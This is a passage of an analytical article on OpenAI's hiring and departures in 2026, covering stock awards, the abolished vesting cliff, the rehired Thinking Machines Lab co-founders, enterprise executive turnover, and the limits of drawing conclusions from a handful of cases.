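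Other technology companies gave employees much less stock before they went public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts share awards at 32.6% of revenue for the software company Palantir, 14.6% for Google and 5.9% for Facebook, with an average of about 6% across 18 companies. OpenAI's awards per employee were about 34 times the usual level, which would make that level roughly $44,000.

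Quartz notes that the $1.5 million average comes from financial projections OpenAI showed to investors, so it is less reliable than an audited figure. Large awards to a small group could also raise the average well above what most employees received. If OpenAI had given 100 people $20 million each, the other 3,900 would have averaged about $1 million. Researchers as well known as these three would presumably have received far more than the average, but it doesn't show how much more.

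Kahn and Goldman argue that new labs such as Thinking Machines Lab can't match what the established companies pay. This is probably true for cash but less obvious for shares. Thinking Machines Lab had about 100 employees in early 2026, so matching OpenAI's average award of $1.5 million each would have cost it $150 million a year, or 1.25% of a company worth $12 billion. OpenAI's $6 billion in awards was about 0.7% of the $830 billion valuation that Fore gives. The start-up could therefore have matched OpenAI's average on paper without giving away an unreasonable amount of the company.

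The bigger difference was how easily employees could turn shares into money. Suppose a researcher has start-up shares worth $60 million on paper but expects only a one-in-four chance of selling them at that price, and otherwise gets nothing. Those shares are worth $15 million on average. OpenAI shares worth $20 million on paper, with a 90% chance of a sale, are worth $18 million on average, and the money would probably arrive sooner. These figures are invented, but they show how someone could sensibly give up the larger award.

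OpenAI employees could sometimes sell their shares before a stock market listing. In August 2026, two former employees said that many people, including some outside leadership, had made about $10 million each when the company arranged a share buyback (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). It is not known whether people hired in January could take part.

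A stock-market listing would have made selling shares even easier, and in January OpenAI was discussing one within a year or two. It confidentially filed the first papers in May or June 2026; sources differ on the month. The original target for the listing was 2026, but by late August chief financial officer Sarah Friar was telling staff it would come in 2027 or sooner.

Zoph and Metz left before any listing, which is only weak evidence that a listing was not what mattered most to them. Employees normally keep the shares they already own when they leave, and the pair's next employers, Google and Meta, were already public companies. Kahn and Goldman report that both companies had offered AI researchers large awards on fast schedules, so that some could sell shares for cash within months. Someone who cared a great deal about being able to sell might therefore have made the same moves.

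How much Zoph and Metz gave up at Thinking Machines Lab is unknown. Co-founders usually hold far more shares than other employees, but they may lose any unvested shares when they leave. If Zoph and Metz expected the start-up to be worth $50 billion, money alone explains their departure less convincingly than it would an ordinary researcher's.

### The end of the vesting cliff

OpenAI had also just changed its vesting rules, which made joining less risky. Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before any of their shares vest, so that people who leave quickly or prove unsuitable get none (HR Grapevine, 2025). OpenAI cut this wait, known as a vesting cliff, to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December.

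Simo announced the change to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that she wanted new employees to take risks at work, and Nusca adds that without the change they might fear losing their jobs before they received any shares. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. Within weeks of her announcement, Simo was arranging to bring back Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

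A simple calculation shows what the change was worth to someone who didn't stay long. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, a comment by a company that sells software for managing shares, describes the usual arrangement, in which the first 25% of an award vests after a year. If the whole award vests in equal monthly steps over four years, the employee owns this much of it on leaving:

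| OpenAI's rule for new employees | After 5 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month cliff, until April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Six-month cliff, April to December 2025 | 0% | 14.6% | 25% |
| No cliff, since December 2025 | 10.4% | 14.6% | 25% |

On an award of $20 million, someone who left after five months would keep about $2.1 million, and someone who left after seven months about $2.9 million. Under the old twelve-month rule, both would have kept none of it. OpenAI's schedule may differ from this one, and senior people often negotiate their own terms.

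OpenAI had abolished its six-month cliff eight months before people on X joked in August that it must have one. Unless Metz had an unusual contract, he had no cliff to wait for, so something else must explain why he stayed seven months.

Carta's comment suggests that OpenAI considered missing out on a talented researcher a bigger risk than having someone leave after six months with a considerable sum. Zoph left after five months and Metz after seven. The new rule didn't necessarily cause either departure, but it made leaving early much cheaper, and would do the same for anyone else OpenAI hired.

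### Computing power and product plans

Kahn and Goldman's other explanations were about the work itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta buy so many chips that suppliers treat them as priority customers, while a new lab may struggle to get enough. But the established labs also need chips to serve their existing customers. A start-up with one small product can use nearly all its chips for research, so a researcher there might not be worse off.

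This explanation fits the three men badly. Chen decided which OpenAI projects received computing power, and none of the three joined his organisation. Zoph's new job was mostly about products and customers. Computing power could have mattered more to Metz and Schoenholz, but nobody close to any of the three has mentioned it. The start-up does seem to have wanted far more capacity than it had, since it signed an agreement with Nvidia in March for computers due to arrive from 2027.

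Unclear product plans are a better explanation. This fits the long disagreement that WIRED's source described and the Journal's report that Zoph and two others wanted more decision-making power. The former researcher also described frustration over products, but thought the company had recently dealt with it.

The start-up released its first model six months later, so it presumably had a plan in January. The people who left may have known that plan well and disliked it. If so, this was an ordinary disagreement about strategy, and OpenAI offered jobs to the people who lost it.

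### Weng's return

In July OpenAI recruited a third co-founder from Thinking Machines Lab, Lilian Weng. She said she was stepping down from the lab because "consistent stress and workload" had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). On 29 July OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

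Constantin's headline correctly puts two days between the announcements, though the article itself dates the first to Tuesday, only one day before the second. The ID number of Weng's post on X, converted to a time in the same way as those of Murati's and Simo's posts, gives noon on Monday 27 July in San Francisco.

Two days is very little time to find a senior job, so Weng and OpenAI had probably been talking before she posted. Her reason could still be true, since someone can be too ill to keep running a start-up and still want to do research elsewhere. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, reports that she had felt guilty about taking sick leave while her colleagues rushed to finish Inkling. She left twelve days after Inkling's release.

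Ramesh also writes that the job at OpenAI will have clearer boundaries, but cites no source for this. It isn't clear that OpenAI is a restful place to work. Simo went on medical leave in April, and TechCentral.ie reports that the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, stepped down that month to recover from cancer.

Zoph and Weng were both having difficulties in their jobs at Thinking Machines Lab before they returned to OpenAI, Zoph over his authority and Weng because of her health. OpenAI may have been good at noticing when former colleagues were ready to move, which is a useful skill but a more modest one than persuading contented people to leave.

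### Recruits from other companies

OpenAI's most prominent hire of the year, Noam Shazeer, had never worked there. Shazeer, who jointly led Google's Gemini models, announced on 17 June that he was joining. Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, and that it "only took 10 years", according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*. Shazeer was the third author of *Switch Transformers*, with Fedus and Zoph, but any reunion at OpenAI was brief, as news of Zoph's departure came two days after Shazeer's announcement.

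Google had itself rehired Shazeer. He joined in 2000, left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in August 2024 under a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The deal also included a licence to Character.AI's technology and brought back several of his colleagues. It was one of the most expensive rehirings in the industry, but he stayed only about 22 months.

Ruoming Pang moved even faster. He left Apple for Meta in July 2025, with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million, then joined OpenAI the following February. OpenAI had pursued him for several months, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026).

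Many of the other recruits came from companies that sell software. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Dresser from Slack, Colin Fleming from the business software company ServiceNow, and the head of Google Cloud's partner programme, Colleen Kapase. It also lists Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw. Apart from Pang and Steinberger, these are the kind of people a company hires to sell more to other companies, so their hiring supports the enterprise explanation for Zoph's return.

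### Hires and exits in 2026

The table covers some of the best-known arrivals and departures. It leaves out most of the people OpenAI hired, whose moves nobody reported.

| Person | Came from, or job at OpenAI | Joined | Left | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| Luke Metz | Thinking Machines Lab | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 months |
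| Denise Dresser | Slack | About January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
| Kaylin Voss | Slack | About March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months |
| Ruoming Pang | Meta | February 2026 | No exit reported | |
| Colleen Kapase | Google Cloud | By June 2026 | No exit reported | |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | Announced June 2026 | No exit reported | |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | Announced July 2026 | No exit reported | |
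| Chris Malone | Head of data centres | March 2025 | August 2026 | 17 months |
| Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | 2024 | April 2026 | About 2 years |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2021 | July 2026 | About 5 years |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer until April 2026 | 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years |

The departure months are when the news came out, and some people stayed a little longer. Lightcap said he would stay a few more weeks. How long Dresser worked at OpenAI is uncertain because her own note implies she started in January, whereas The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* puts her time there at nine months. Voss ran sales in the Americas and resigned a week after Dresser, her former boss.

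Lightcap's departure was the most significant of these for the company. He joined in 2018 and built its first finance, legal, personnel and sales teams. In January he gave up responsibility for enterprise products and engineering. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reports that in April he stepped down as chief operating officer to work on "special projects", including a joint venture to sell software to businesses. He announced his departure on 11 August, saying he wanted to start something new.

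Heidecke left after OpenAI reorganised its safety teams and brought them closer to its research teams. He had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Within about three weeks in July, OpenAI lost Heidecke and rehired Weng, though for a different job.

He was one of several people who left the company's safety and ethics side. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also names Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

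By late August Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures in 2026, and Malone's was the 14th, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. The Next Web counted seven departures or replacements since April. The totals depend heavily on who counts as senior. Malone, for instance, reported to a vice-president by the time he left.

### Can OpenAI draw people back at will?

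The founders of Thinking Machines Lab are a rough test of whether OpenAI can rehire former staff when it wants them. All six had worked at OpenAI. Zoph, Metz and Weng returned there, Tulloch went to Meta, and Murati and Schulman stayed at the lab. Three of six returning in under eighteen months is a high proportion, particularly as founders usually have strong reasons to stay with their own company.

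Some of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 also returned in less than a month, according to Gizmodo. Rehiring is less risky for both sides than hiring a stranger, because OpenAI knows what these people can do and they know what working there is like.

It is an overstatement to say that OpenAI can recruit people "at will". Journalists report on former employees who accept an offer but rarely hear about those who decline, so OpenAI's success rate is unknown. It may have asked Schulman several times to come back, or never asked him. The January hires also took several weeks to arrange, and hiring Pang took several months, though some of these moves looked sudden because the public learned of them only at the end.

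### Does it struggle to keep them?

Zoph, Metz, Dresser and Voss all joined OpenAI in 2026 and left within nine months. OpenAI appears to be much better at hiring people than at keeping them.

Three of those four, however, worked in the enterprise business, as did several others who left. Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, left in April, and Lightcap had led enterprise products until January. By the end of August, Zoph, Dresser and Lightcap, who together had run products, revenue and commercial operations, had all left or announced that they were leaving. OpenAI was clearly having trouble settling on leaders for its enterprise business. That is a narrower problem than being unable to keep staff, and it is little evidence of whether OpenAI can keep researchers, since Metz is the only clear example of one among the four.

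OpenAI may also have been glad to see some of them go. One of Axios's sources said the August departures were a long-overdue removal of leaders who had performed badly. Another said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI hired Dali Rajic from the cybersecurity company Wiz to replace Dresser. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) also interprets the reorganisation as a deliberate reassignment of responsibilities before the stock-market listing, but concedes that so many exits in so short a time are unusual.

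This explanation calls for caution because companies often describe departures as planned after they happen, and an anonymous source who blames those who left may well be close to those who remain. It also doesn't show that OpenAI recruits well. If Dresser was a weak leader, OpenAI had chosen her only months earlier. Brockman told the Journal that, because of the attention on OpenAI, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why so many new executives left within a year.

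Counting every exit as a failure to keep people would be misleading, because some had little to do with either recruiting or poor performance. Simo left her post because of illness. Weil left as OpenAI was breaking up his science unit and moving its work into other research groups, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers published a letter responding to the allegations.

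### Do the labs trade the same few people?

Well-known researchers move both to and from OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta hired four OpenAI researchers at once (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). OpenAI hired Pang from Meta in February 2026. In April three leaders of OpenAI's data-centre programme left for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026), and Metz followed in August. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June, and ten weeks later Google announced Zoph's return.

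On this view, OpenAI's short-lived success with Zoph and Metz doesn't show a particular strength or weakness in the company. Every frontier lab wants researchers who have already trained large models, few people have done it at the highest level, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets those who have change employers whenever they like. When each lab keeps raising its offers to the same people, each will hire some and later lose some to its competitors.

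This reading fits the researchers in the table better than the other two do, but it fits the enterprise hires badly. Dresser and Voss came from Slack, Fleming from ServiceNow and Rajic from Wiz, and none of these companies trains frontier models. Even among researchers, "the same few people" describes those whom journalists follow. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and was advertising more than 450 jobs in the United States in February 2026. Most of the people it hired that year had probably never been the subject of a news story.

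### What so few cases can support

The January hires show that OpenAI could attract three experienced former employees, two of them co-founders of another company, but could not keep at least two of the three for a year. Three people are too few to show how often rehired employees leave. If Schoenholz is still at OpenAI, two of the three have left, and even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the departure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because they moved together and worked for the same manager.

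Adding more names from the news wouldn't make the sample much better, because the press is more likely to report that a senior executive left after five months than that one stayed for five years. The 14 senior departures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people OpenAI had at that level. If it had 50, it lost 28% of them in eight months, which would be alarming. If it had 200, it lost 7%, which might be ordinary.

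A fair comparison would start with everyone whom a lab hired in a given period, whether or not they were famous, and count how many were still there after six, twelve and twenty-four months. It would have to allow for recent arrivals. Suppose a lab has hired ten researchers. One leaves after five months. Three others have been there for six months so far, and of the six who have been there longer, one leaves after seven months. Two out of ten have left, which suggests that the lab keeps 80%. But the three newer researchers haven't yet had the chance to leave in their seventh month. The usual method multiplies the share who stayed at each point, which gives

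9/10 × 5/6 = 75%

The same figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would show whether OpenAI loses people faster than its competitors or its departures just get more attention. The counts would need to separate resignations from dismissals, and researchers from business executives, since the two groups seem to leave for different reasons.

Judging the rehiring of former staff would also require knowing how many OpenAI approached, how many accepted, and whether they stayed longer than newcomers in similar jobs. The effect of abolishing the vesting cliff should be visible in the same records. Employees who joined before April 2025 had to wait twelve months for their first shares. If that wait kept people from leaving, a higher proportion of those who joined after December 2025 would leave in their first year.
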